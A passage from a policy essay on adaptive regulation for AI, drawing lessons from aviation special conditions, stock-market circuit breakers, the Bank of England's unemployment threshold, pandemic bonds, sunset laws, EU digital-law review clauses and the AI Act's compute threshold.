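The FAA grounded the US fleet on the day of the second incident, and authorities in other countries did the same. In April, the FAA approved Boeing's new battery design, which added insulation between the cells and a sealed steel enclosure around the whole battery, with a duct to carry smoke and gas out of the aircraft. Investigators never determined exactly what caused the short circuit in Boston, but the enclosure would limit the damage whatever the cause. If an AI model behaves dangerously for unknown reasons, regulators could similarly restrict what it can reach while researchers investigate.

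Special conditions have not led to a general rule for every kind of lithium battery. In April 2026 the FAA still treated non-rechargeable lithium batteries on the Boeing 757 as novel or unusual (*Special Conditions*, 2026). The numbering suggests that the agency issued about 530 sets of special conditions for large aircraft between the two documents, or almost 30 a year. By Kaplow's reasoning, a regulator should write a general rule once the same question comes up often. Special conditions are easy to write, which may have made a general rule less urgent.

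### Speed, direction and who could start a revision

The table compares the four institutions.

| Institution | Speed | Direction of change | Who or what could start a revision | When the evidence was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA air standards | Review due every five years, often late | Both stricter and looser | A date in the statute, enforced by courts if necessary | The EPA changed which particles it measured |
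| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Two years to write, then two and a half until the first major revision | Mostly looser | The NIH, with expert advice | Researchers had taken unnecessary precautions for a few years |
| Montreal Protocol | Adjustments usually in force within a year | Mostly stricter | Member governments, after regular scientific assessments | Governments brought the phase-out forward |
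| Aviation special conditions | Three years to write those for the 787, nine days from the first fire to the grounding | Stricter after the fires | A manufacturer's application, or the FAA after an incident | The 787 stayed on the ground for three months |

None of these institutions rewrote its rules within weeks. Only the FAA acted within days, because it could stop flights first and work out a permanent solution later. After a jump in AI capability, a similar power would be more useful than a faster review schedule, unless the model's weights are already public.

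The starting point also determined who bore the consequences of mistakes. Biologists started with strict rules and lost research time when the danger proved small. Governments started with modest limits on CFCs, and the extra CFCs released before they tightened those limits will remain in the atmosphere for decades. When harm is hard to reverse, it therefore seems better to start with strict rules and relax them later, even though the people bound by them will push to loosen them from the first day.

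Most of these institutions had set triggers for review, so they did not have to wait for someone to notice a problem. The air quality reviews and ozone assessments followed a schedule, and the FAA's work on a new design began when a manufacturer submitted an application. The recombinant DNA process, by contrast, began because a few scientists volunteered to restrain their own field, and other scientists may not do the same when commercial stakes are higher.

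### Uncertainty and capture

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor who has long advocated adaptive regulation, takes its drawbacks seriously. He helped organise the 2016 conference at which Oye spoke. According to IRGC's summary of the conference, the prospect of revision can discourage investment. A company may hesitate to build an expensive plant if the rules could change before the plant has paid for itself. The organisers propose planning the revisions so that companies know when they will happen and what evidence will count. After a capability jump, however, a regulator may have to choose between keeping to the promised schedule and responding in time.

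Revision also creates more opportunities for capture, in which regulated companies come to steer the regulator. Arden Rowell and Wiener, in *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, stress that regulators should plan for how companies will react to rules, including by circumventing them. Granger Morgan, another organiser of the conference, suggested asking "red teams" to look for ways around a rule before it takes effect. Capture can also happen without bad faith. The FAA depended on Boeing because Boeing knew more about the aircraft, and AI regulators will often depend on developers for the same reason.

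Separating those who assess the evidence from those who write the rules makes capture harder, but it doesn't supply missing knowledge. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA set up panels of independent experts whenever manufacturers introduce new technology, as early in certification as possible. For AI, such experts would also need access to unreleased models, because otherwise they could study a jump in capability only after the model's release.

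Bennear and Wiener (2021) point out in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* that every US president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, yet progress toward making them routine has been slow. They blame this partly on a mismatch between the goals of the reviews and the institutions that carry them out. A review meant to remove obsolete rules, for example, may teach regulators little about how to write better ones.

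Wiener also considers whether adjustments should be automatic or left to officials, according to the Harvard Kennedy School's *Adaptive Regulation* (2019). An automatic adjustment gives companies less opportunity to lobby when the evidence arrives, but it can respond only to evidence its drafters thought to include. If the FAA had tied its response to overcharging, the only cause of battery fires that it and Boeing expected, neither 2013 incident would have grounded the 787.

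## Automatic triggers in finance and public health

Automatic triggers are attractive when a sudden change leaves little time for debate. Stock exchanges, the Bank of England and the World Bank have tied actions to published numbers, and events have since tested the design of these triggers.

### US stock market circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall by a set amount. US exchanges adopted market-wide breakers in October 1988, a year after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost almost 23% in one day. *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how close the markets came to shutting down the day after the 1987 crash. Options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating, and rumours spread that clearing houses had failed. Regulators wanted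 to replace such halts with planned pauses.

The exchanges set the limits in index points. A fall of 250 points stopped trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 stopped it for two. In 1988 these limits equalled 12% and 19% of the index, but by July 1996 rising share prices had reduced them to 4.5% and 7%. The rule had become stricter without any change to its text, as had happened with the Delaney clause.

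The working group that recommended the breakers had foreseen this problem and expected quarterly reviews to keep the limits at about 12% and 20%. Regulators also had to renew the breakers every year, as they were a pilot programme. Yet the limits stayed the same for more than eight years. In July 1996 and again that October, the SEC urged the exchanges to raise them. By November a fall of 4.1% would have stopped trading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. The exchanges raised the limits to 350 and 550 points in early 1997.

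On 27 October 1997, during a financial crisis in Asia, the Dow fell 350 points by 2:36 p.m. and circuit breakers halted trading for the first time. The fall was only 4.54%, and the index had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed after half an hour, but prices reached the 550-point limit 24 minutes later, and the market closed early. The next day the index rose 4.7%. If the limit had still been 12% of the index, it would have been about 926 points, well above the day's fall of 554.

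All the firms SEC staff interviewed thought the first limit was too low, and most had waited out the halt. In April 1998 the exchanges switched to limits of 10%, 20% and 30%, and began recalculating the equivalent number of points every quarter.

The new limits were too loose for the next emergency, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow dropped about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes, and some shares briefly traded for a penny. Trading continued because the fall never reached 10%, and the rules allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m. anyway. A much narrower trigger did work. After a leading futures contract fell rapidly by 5%, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in it for five seconds, and the crash ended at about that time.

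The exchanges redesigned the circuit breakers in 2012. A fall of 7% or 13% now stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens at or after 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The exchanges calculate the limits daily from the S&P 500 instead of the Dow. Individual shares have their own price limits. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) compares the history of the limits to a pendulum because the exchanges loosened them after 1997 and tightened them after 2010.

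### The four halts of March 2020

The redesigned breakers halted trading four times in ten days at the start of the Covid pandemic.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The trading halts worked well. Exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities on time, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The weakest part was the futures exchange, where staff heard about each halt on a conference call and then stopped trading by hand. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts.

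It is harder to tell whether the halts calmed traders. The MWCB Working Group, made up of exchanges, the industry's self-regulator and advisers from trading firms, concluded that they did, because prices became less volatile after trading resumed. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually most volatile, so volatility would probably have fallen somewhat without a halt. The exchanges were also judging their own mechanism, as was their trade body, the World Federation of Exchanges, when it found circuit breakers effective.

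*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results from a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in an affected group with changes in a comparison group. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading resumed, but so did trading volume, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts helped stabilise the market.

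Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, doubts that the halts were necessary. According to Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen saw no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market as prices approached the limit and thinks the market would probably have functioned without the halts. The two views are compatible, since a halt can bring in buyers even if the market would have functioned without it. Four halts in a single crisis are too few to settle the matter.

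### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after its main share index fell 45% in three months the previous summer. A 5% move in either direction would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m., and trading halted for 15 minutes. The index reached the 7% limit at 1:33. In a statement the next morning, printed in Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016), the regulator said the halt had had some calming effect and promised to adjust the rules with experience. On 7 January the index hit the first limit at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58. Kankanews (2016) reports that trading lasted less than two minutes between the two halts. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, conceding that it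 had done more harm than good.

China's limits of 5% and 7% were almost the same as the limits that had failed in New York in 1997, which by then equalled 4.5% and 7.1%. In both cases the limits were low and close together, and reaching the second ended the trading day. US regulators had published this diagnosis of the New York failure in 1998.

### The magnet effect

China's regulator blamed the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a price limit is reached, making it more likely that the market reaches it. Subrahmanyam set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). Suppose a fund has to sell some shares today and would normally spread the sales over the afternoon. If the index is down 6% and the market will close if it falls 7%, the fund might not be able to sell later, so it sells everything now. Other investors do the same, and their sales push the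 fall to 7%.

Buyers also have a reason to hold back. In the model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), anyone who owns shares during a halt cannot respond to news. Prices therefore have to fall further before anyone will buy.

The effect is hard to detect because the bad news that brings a market near its limit may keep pushing prices down. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, tried to separate the two by examining Chinese futures prices minute by minute. They found sudden price jumps in 13 of 2,700 minutes (0.48%) before the breaker was introduced and in 10 of 624 minutes (1.60%) while it was in force. Jumps also became more likely as the index approached the limit. In a comparison period when the index also fell sharply but there was no breaker, closeness to the same level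 made no significant difference to the likelihood of a jump.

But Jian and colleagues found no increase in ordinary volatility near the limit and no greater chance of prices falling from one minute to the next. Their result is based on ten jumps and excludes everything after each 5% halt, so it does not cover the fast drops from 5% to 7% that made the breaker notorious.

Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order-driven markets*, did cover those drops. Using more than 30 million observations of individual shares, they found that prices tended to fall further near both limits, especially the one that closed the market for the day. Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, also found a magnet effect in the index and individual shares. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because all of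 it comes from the same two days, when a single wave of selling affected most shares at once.

Other factors may also have contributed. Jian and colleagues describe the four days as free of major economic shocks, but Kankanews mentions disappointing economic data and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. The regulator denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

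Evidence of a magnet effect in the United States is mixed. On the day of the 1997 halts, the Dow came within seven points of the first limit at 1:59 p.m. and then recovered about 70 points, which is evidence against a strong effect. But after trading resumed, S&P 500 shares fell 0.10% a minute, compared with 0.03% before the first halt. Nearly all the firms interviewed believed that the second limit had attracted prices, but SEC staff thought one event could not prove it.

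Chen and colleagues measured how futures prices behaved at every distance from the nearest limit between 2013 and 2020, so they did not have to rely on such rare events. Volatility and trading rose as prices neared the limit, as their model predicted. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Dong, Chen and colleagues studied nine halts in six countries in March 2020. Price movements accelerated before the limits, but trading volume fell in most cases, which does not look like a rush to sell.

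The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group denied any magnet effect in March 2020, pointing out that prices kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to the limits. This argument is weak, because a magnet effect concerns how prices approach a limit, and prices can still fall after reaching it. Better evidence is that on 11 March the index fell 6.07% and then turned back without reaching the limit.

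On balance, the magnet effect seems real but depends on the design. It is most plausible where a limit is close and reaching that limit closes the market for the day. Chen recommends scaling limits to a market's normal volatility, which would make them wider in China than in the United States, and advises regulators to look for direct signs of disorder as well as falling prices. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a mathematical model that tying a halt to volatility instead of price weakens the magnet effect.

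AI developers could behave similarly. A company that expects a capability threshold to delay its next model has a reason to release the model before testers can establish that it has crossed the threshold.

### The Bank of England's unemployment threshold

In August 2013 the Bank of England announced that it would not consider raising its interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment, then 7.8%, had fallen to 7%. It wanted people to borrow and invest without worrying that the first good economic news would push rates up. The promise would lapse if the Bank forecast inflation of 2.5% or more 18 to 24 months ahead, if the public's expectations of inflation became unstable, or if low rates threatened the financial system.

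The Bank's forecasts implied that unemployment would take about three years to reach 7%. In January 2014, less than six months after the announcement, the official figure was 7.1%. Employers had hired far more people than the Bank expected while output per worker stagnated, so unemployment had fallen even though the Bank believed the economy still had plenty of unused capacity.

The Bank replaced the threshold in February 2014, before unemployment crossed it. It said it would judge spare capacity from a wide range of indicators and that any rate rises would be gradual. Unemployment fell below 7% in figures published that April, but the Bank did not raise its rate until November 2017.

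The Bank kept its promise to hold rates low while the economy was weak, even though it dropped its 7% unemployment threshold just before reaching it. It would therefore be unfair to treat the Bank with the suspicion that a company invites when it drops a pause commitment. The Bank had also said that reaching 7% would prompt a review, not an automatic rate rise. An automatic trigger would have forced it to raise rates in the spring of 2014 because of a misleading number. However, the Bank's caution meant that businesses learned little about what would happen after unemployment reached 7%.

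### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds in 2017 and arranged a further $105 million of cover through similar contracts. Investors received high interest, which donor governments helped to pay. In return, investors would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions, and the money would go to poor countries fighting the disease.

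The bonds' conditions for an Ebola payout included at least 250 deaths in total and at least 20 in a second country. An outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 killed almost 2,300 people, but only a handful died in neighbouring Uganda, so the bonds paid nothing. A separate cash fund with looser conditions gave Congo about $60 million.

Covid easily met the tests for deaths and geographical spread set by the World Bank's pandemic bonds. But the bonds could not pay until 12 weeks after the outbreak began, and only if cases in eligible countries were still growing. An outside firm confirmed on 17 April 2020 that the outbreak had met all the conditions, more than five weeks after the World Health Organization had called it a pandemic. The bonds and related contracts paid $195.84 million, which the World Bank divided among 64 countries, an average of about $3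 million each.

Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the bonds were badly designed because money does the most good early in an outbreak. The bonds' defenders replied that investors would not have bought them on looser terms, or would have demanded much more interest. The defenders were partly right, because an investor who expects to lose everything once in 20 years needs at least 5% a year in extra interest to break even, while one who expects to lose everything once in five years needs at least 20%. With a fixed budget, donors could buy four times as much cover for the rarer event.

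This is a good defence of covering only severe outbreaks, but a weaker one of the 12-week wait. Covid would have met the other conditions eventually, so a shorter wait would mainly have made investors lose their money sooner. The second-country condition is also hard to justify as a measure of need, since Congo's outbreak was deadly enough without spreading widely to another country.

### Where the triggers failed

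Each of the six parts of a trigger caused trouble in at least one of these cases.

| Part | Case | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | Bank of England, 2013–14 | Unemployment fell although much of the economy's capacity was still unused |
| Measurement | Pandemic bonds, Covid | The bonds could not pay until 12 weeks after the outbreak began |
| Level | US circuit breakers, 1988–97 | Limits in points shrank as share prices rose |
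| Response | China, 2016 | Closing the market for the day gave investors a reason to sell first |
| Decision-maker | Pandemic bonds, Ebola | An outside firm applied the formula, and nobody could waive the second-country condition |
| Condition for release | US circuit breakers, October 1997 | The second halt kept the market closed until the next day, although traders considered it orderly |

The US limits failed in 1997 despite a plan to review them. The exchanges later tied the limits to the current value of the index, which was more reliable because nobody had to remember to update them. This works only if the size of a dangerous fall grows with the index. For AI, a threshold that rises automatically with the ability of the best models could permit the abilities it was meant to catch.

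Rehearsals can reveal some of these problems before an emergency. US markets test their breakers four times a year. Staff preparing a test in 2019 discovered that the main exchanges had different plans for reopening after a 20% fall, a situation that had never occurred. The exchanges agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the month of the four halts. Rehearsals are less useful for finding a magnet effect, because traders in a test have no money at stake.

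AI capability is much harder to measure than anything in these cases. The S&P 500 has a published formula and a new value every second. Counts of cases and deaths are slower and miss many people, especially where few get tested, but doctors broadly agree on what they are counting. But one model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the setup. The smooth trading halts of March 2020 are therefore weak evidence that an automatic trigger would work for AI. The failures are more worrying because they happened despite much better data.

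## Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews in practice

The triggers in finance and public health all relied on somebody measuring the right thing in time. A sunset clause relies only on a calendar, which is an advantage when capability is so hard to measure. But the date may not prompt legislators to reconsider a rule properly, and it may not fall when a review is most needed.

### How an expiry date shifts the burden of action

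Blocking a law is much easier than passing one, so inertia favors keeping a permanent law and letting a temporary one expire. Suppose two chambers and a president must all agree to repeal or renew a rule, and each independently has a 70% chance of wanting to keep it. A permanent rule survives 97% of the time, because repeal requires all three to oppose it. A temporary rule survives only 34% of the time, because renewal requires all three to support it. The difference comes entirely from the default, since opinions are the same in both cases. In practice, politicians influence one another, so the gap is usually smaller.

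*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) describes a debate in the First US Congress over whether an import tax should expire. Some members thought an expiry date was unnecessary because a later Congress could repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single chamber could block the repeal. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law, and even the constitution, to expire after 19 years.

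Gersen thinks temporary laws are particularly suited to newly recognised risks. After a frightening event, people often overestimate the danger, and politicians can rarely resist the pressure to act. A temporary law lets them act at once and settle the long-term policy later, when they know more and the public is calmer. It also gives lobbyists a reason to be honest, since they will face the same legislators again at renewal. Temporary laws don't necessarily take more effort overall than permanent ones, because opponents have little reason to fight to repeal a law that will soon expire.

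Gersen concedes that legislators may examine a law less carefully because it is temporary. If the first decision was right, legislators also learn little from a renewal vote, and opponents get a chance to end a good law. Kysar (2011) is more sceptical and argues that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. An expiry date forces a decision but does not require anyone to collect evidence beforehand.

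The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás argues for experimental laws. Such a law applies for a limited time, often to a limited group or area, and lawmakers commit to evaluating it before extending it. For example, a government might allow driverless taxis in two districts for two years and compare accidents there with accidents elsewhere. The comparison provides evidence that an ordinary sunset clause does not. But if AI capability jumps during the trial, the results may describe systems that are no longer in use.

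### Sunset laws in the US states

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. These laws mostly set expiry dates for agencies and licensing boards, and reformers hoped they would eliminate the ones that were no longer needed.

Texas has one of the most developed sunset systems. *The Texas Sunset Review Process* (Mulverhill, 2017) explains that about 130 state bodies come up for review, usually every 12 years. Each body first evaluates itself. The Sunset Advisory Commission, which has a staff of about 30, then investigates, holds a public hearing and recommends changes. Unless the legislature then passes a bill, the body closes after a year of winding down. The process takes almost two years.

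Since 1977 Texas has carried out 603 reviews, abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, and abolished another 54 while moving or merging their functions (Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*). In 2025, for example, legislators ended the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass its sunset bill, but they moved the lottery to the state's licensing department.

The table compares Texas with other states. The figures for Ohio and the group of ten states come from Baugus and Bose's *Sunset Legislation in the States* (2015), and those for South Carolina come from the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006).

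| State | Period | Reviews | Bodies or laws ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1977–2025 | 603 | 42 (96 including transfers and mergers) | 7% (16%) |
| Ohio | 2005–2010 | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Ten other states, including Texas | Various years, 2006–2014 | 231 | 25 | 11% |
| South Carolina | About 20 years to 1998 | 117 | 2 | 2% |

Ohio's share is high because the state reviews many small boards and ad hoc committees. Ending a committee that has stopped meeting is easy, so the number of closures is a poor measure of success. Government can also grow under a sunset law. Florida ended 90 agencies after 1978 but created 104, as Daniels reports in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*.

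The better argument for the Texas system is that it gets other changes enacted. Mulverhill reports that legislators enact about 80% of the commission's recommendations, compared with roughly 20% of all bills. In the 2018–19 review, they cut the number of alcohol licences and permits from 75 to 36. Yet the commission says the alcohol laws had hardly changed since 1935. The alcohol agency had presumably come up for review before on its 12-year cycle, so scheduled reviews had left obsolete rules in place for decades.

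The threat of closure is also less credible when the body is essential. The Texas legislature failed to pass bills renewing the transport department in 2009 and the medical board in 2017, and the governor called a special session each time. Nobody seriously intended to stop maintaining roads or licensing doctors. Legislators who know this can use the deadline to bargain over something else.

#### What statistical studies found

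Jonathan Waller compared state budgets in a 2009 dissertation, which Baugus and Bose summarise. States with sunset laws spent slightly less per person, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The Texas commission, which is judging its own work, estimates that the process has saved or raised $1.1 billion, and that the state gets back $17 for every dollar it spends on the commission. Both findings could be true, because $1.1 billion over four decades is tiny compared with the Texas budget.

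A newer study found a far more favourable result. *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) uses data from 1963 to 2021 to compare economic changes in states after they adopted sunset provisions with changes in other states over the same years. The summary of their data reports a 59.8% increase in GDP per person. Quandt's account of the research, the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, reports an increase of about 27% within ten years.

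Even the lower figure is hard to believe. It would mean about 2.4 percentage points of extra annual growth for a decade, mostly from reviewing agencies and licensing boards. Other events of the late 1970s may explain part of it. Alaska, for instance, adopted its sunset law in 1977, the year oil began to flow through its new pipeline. Quandt acknowledges that the average effect shrinks when the comparison leaves out poorly matched states. A second method, which compares each state with a weighted mix of other states, gave a robust result only for Tennessee, at about $3,000 per person.

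Quandt also found, more plausibly, that the gains came mainly in the early rounds, when legislators could remove a backlog of useless agencies, and that later reviews became routine as agencies learned how to survive them. If that is right, most of a sunset law's benefit comes from clearing the backlog once.

#### Why states gave them up

By about 1990, 12 of the 36 states that had passed sunset laws had repealed or suspended them. In a 2001 survey, half of the 32 responding states that had ever had a sunset process said they had dropped it. South Carolina did so in 1998 because the reviews cost far more than they saved. Its auditors had recommended ending 15 programmes or agencies, but the state had ended two minor ones.

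Daniels cites research by Richard Kearney which found that nearly all the states that gave up on sunset laws had weak legislatures, whose part-time members and few professional staff could not manage the reviews. Earlier research had found that such legislatures were also the most likely to adopt sunset laws, because they wanted more control over the executive. A legislature that set expiry dates for AI rules without hiring people who could assess the technology would probably have the same problem.

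### Two security laws

Congress rarely puts expiry dates on whole agencies, but it has put them on some important security laws. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, gave investigators new surveillance powers, several of which were due to expire at the end of 2005. This was close to the situation Gersen describes, with a new risk and a frightened public. After a short extension, Congress made nearly all the expiring powers permanent in March 2006. It kept extending the others, including a power to demand business records, often with little change.

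The most useful deadline came in June 2015. Two years earlier, Edward Snowden had revealed that the government was using the business records power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Supporters of the power needed Congress to renew it, which gave reformers leverage, and Congress ended the bulk collection as part of the deal. The sunset clause worked, but it had not exposed the bulk collection, which continued for two years after Snowden's disclosure because the power was not due to expire until 2015.

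The three remaining powers lapsed in March 2020. By that May, both chambers had voted to renew them but had passed different versions, President Trump had threatened a veto, and no version became law. Investigators could still use the old powers in cases that had begun before the lapse. The powers ended under the sunset clause because Congress failed to agree on how to keep them, not because it had decided they were unnecessary.

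The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a clearer case of a law that lapsed despite broad support. It protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with the government and one another. Congress set it to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. A government shutdown began the next day, and the law lapsed for about six weeks until a spending bill revived it. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports a second lapse since then.

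A stopgap spending bill in September 2026 moved the expiry date of the cyber threat-sharing law to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). In early December the law was still in force, but it would lapse within days unless Congress acted. Banks, utilities and other industries wanted it extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The White House also wanted a more permanent solution. But Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insisted that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Because the law was temporary, Paul could hold up its renewal simply by refusing, whereas he would have needed a majority to repeal a permanent law.

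Business groups told Congress that AI threats made it urgent to renew the cybersecurity information-sharing law (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Damage from the lapses is harder to show. The six-week gap ended in November 2025, and the law was in force throughout the autumn of 2026, so a lapse at the time cannot explain any rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn.

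There may still have been less visible damage. The IT Nerd (2026), in *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, reports warnings that a lapse could discourage companies from sharing information. It also quotes Doc McConnell of the security firm Finite State, who calls short renewals counterproductive. A company deciding whether to build a system for sharing threat data will want to know its legal protection will last longer than three months. But these are predictions by people who want the law renewed, and nobody seems to have published figures on how much sharing fell.

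### Scheduled reviews in eight EU digital laws

The European Union relies more on review clauses than on sunsets. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) examines eight digital laws that the EU adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. It codes each law on 14 criteria in four groups, which cover how officials monitor the law's effects, what prompts a revision, how officials can change it, and who is responsible for learning from experience.

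Scheduled reviews were common, usually every three to five years. Under the AI Act, the Commission must assess the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses every year, and other parts of the Act, such as enforcement, every four years. About three-quarters of the laws also require someone to collect data on their effects.

The laws were much weaker on noticing change quickly. Only the Digital Services Act requires anything close to real-time monitoring, and only for very large platforms and search engines. Only the AI Act and the Chips Act define indicators for judging how well they work, and those indicators have limited force. The AI Act lists technological developments among the grounds for revision, but it requires the Commission to propose changes only "if necessary". The Commission judges what is necessary, so even an enormous jump in AI capability would not automatically lead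 to a proposal. Under all eight laws, only the Commission can start a revision. Schrepel would let national authorities and technical bodies force a review when a stated threshold is met.

This last finding partly reflects the EU's treaties, which generally give the Commission the sole right to propose legislation. The drafters of a digital law cannot change that, but they could let other bodies force the Commission to carry out a review and publish its reasons for doing nothing.

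The study's main limit is that it codes the text of laws, not what happens under them. The quarterly reviews of US circuit breakers, for example, would have scored well even though they were neglected. Most of the EU laws are also too new to have gone through a full review cycle, and the Cyber Resilience Act's first review is not due until 2030. Some of the coding is debatable. Schrepel states that the Commission can add uses to the AI Act's high-risk list but cannot remove them, whereas Article 7(3) of the Act allows removal under certain conditions. A second person coding the same laws independently might have caught this.

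### Expiry dates in AI laws and bills

AI laws with expiry dates differ in what would lapse. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 requires some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI and created an office that can try out rules with companies and learn from the results. The legislature set the act to expire in May 2025, then extended it to July 2027. If legislators don't renew it again, both the disclosure rules and the office will end.

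A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a government testing programme before release. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If Congress did nothing, the safeguard would lapse, perhaps when models were far more dangerous than those the senators had in mind.

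A sunset clause can also limit a ban on regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban would have expired in 2035, and states would have regained their powers without a vote in Congress. The Senate removed the provision in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

An expiry date makes such a ban less objectionable, but ten years is a very long time in this field. The best score on the FrontierMath benchmark rose from 2% to 94% in less than two years. After a jump like that, states could have acted only if Congress had first passed a law to lift the ban, so the ban would in effect have been permanent. A two-year ban would have carried less risk but given companies less certainty.

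### A date unrelated to the jump

The main objection to sunset clauses is that expiry dates are set years ahead, without knowing when a jump will occur. If a jump is equally likely at any time, the average wait for the next expiry date is half the term. On the 12-year Texas cycle, the average wait is six years, and the chance of an expiry date within six months after the jump is about 4%. With annual renewal, the average wait is six months and the chance is 50%.

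Shorter terms, however, make accidental lapses more likely. Suppose each renewal has a 5% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the law's merits, such as a shutdown or a dispute over another issue. Over a decade, a law that needs renewal every ten years has a 5% risk of lapsing by accident, while one that needs renewal every year has a 40% risk. Frequent deadlines also leave less time to prepare for each renewal, and the Texas process would not fit into a year.

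The objection is therefore strong against a sunset clause used as the only defence against a jump, but weaker against one used as a backstop. A trigger works only if its drafters chose the right variable, and a discretionary review happens only if officials choose to start it. A fixed date forces a review even if nobody noticed the jump or those who noticed kept quiet. Drafters can combine a date with a trigger by requiring that a rule be reopened on a fixed date or soon after a stated event, whichever comes first.

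A fixed date could also trigger a review of a rule without threatening to end it. Manns (2025), in *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, proposes that inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, periodically check whether the benefits of major regulations still justify their costs. Manns recommends a pilot study first, which seems wise given that the states have had expensive reviews that changed little.

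Drafters should choose between a sunset and a review clause by asking what happens if legislators do nothing. Emergency powers and bans on regulation are good candidates for a sunset, because ordinary law returns when they expire. A review clause is safer for a safeguard against severe harm, because a deadlocked legislature would otherwise let the safeguard lapse without meaning to. Drafters can go further and make limits tighten by default, as in the Montreal Protocol.

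## AI laws that use compute thresholds

An AI law with a review clause or an expiry date still has to specify which systems it covers until legislators revisit it. The European Union, California and New York do this partly by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model.

### How the EU came to count operations

The EU added a compute threshold to the AI Act while it was still a draft, after ChatGPT had made it unworkable to sort systems by purpose. The 2021 draft avoided naming particular technologies so that its categories would last, but such broad wording works well only for new varieties of a familiar product. Legislators therefore added a chapter with requirements that apply to the model itself, whatever people use it for.

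Under that chapter, companies that offer general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", the company must also test it for dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

This is only a presumption, so a company can argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can also add a smaller model that is just as capable, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. If a better training method caused the next jump, this power would probably be more useful than the threshold, but somebody would still have to notice the model and the Commission would have to act.

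The Commission can also change the threshold or add benchmarks and other indicators through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. US officials, by contrast, needed a new statute to replace MTOPS in the computer export controls.

### The threshold in California and New York

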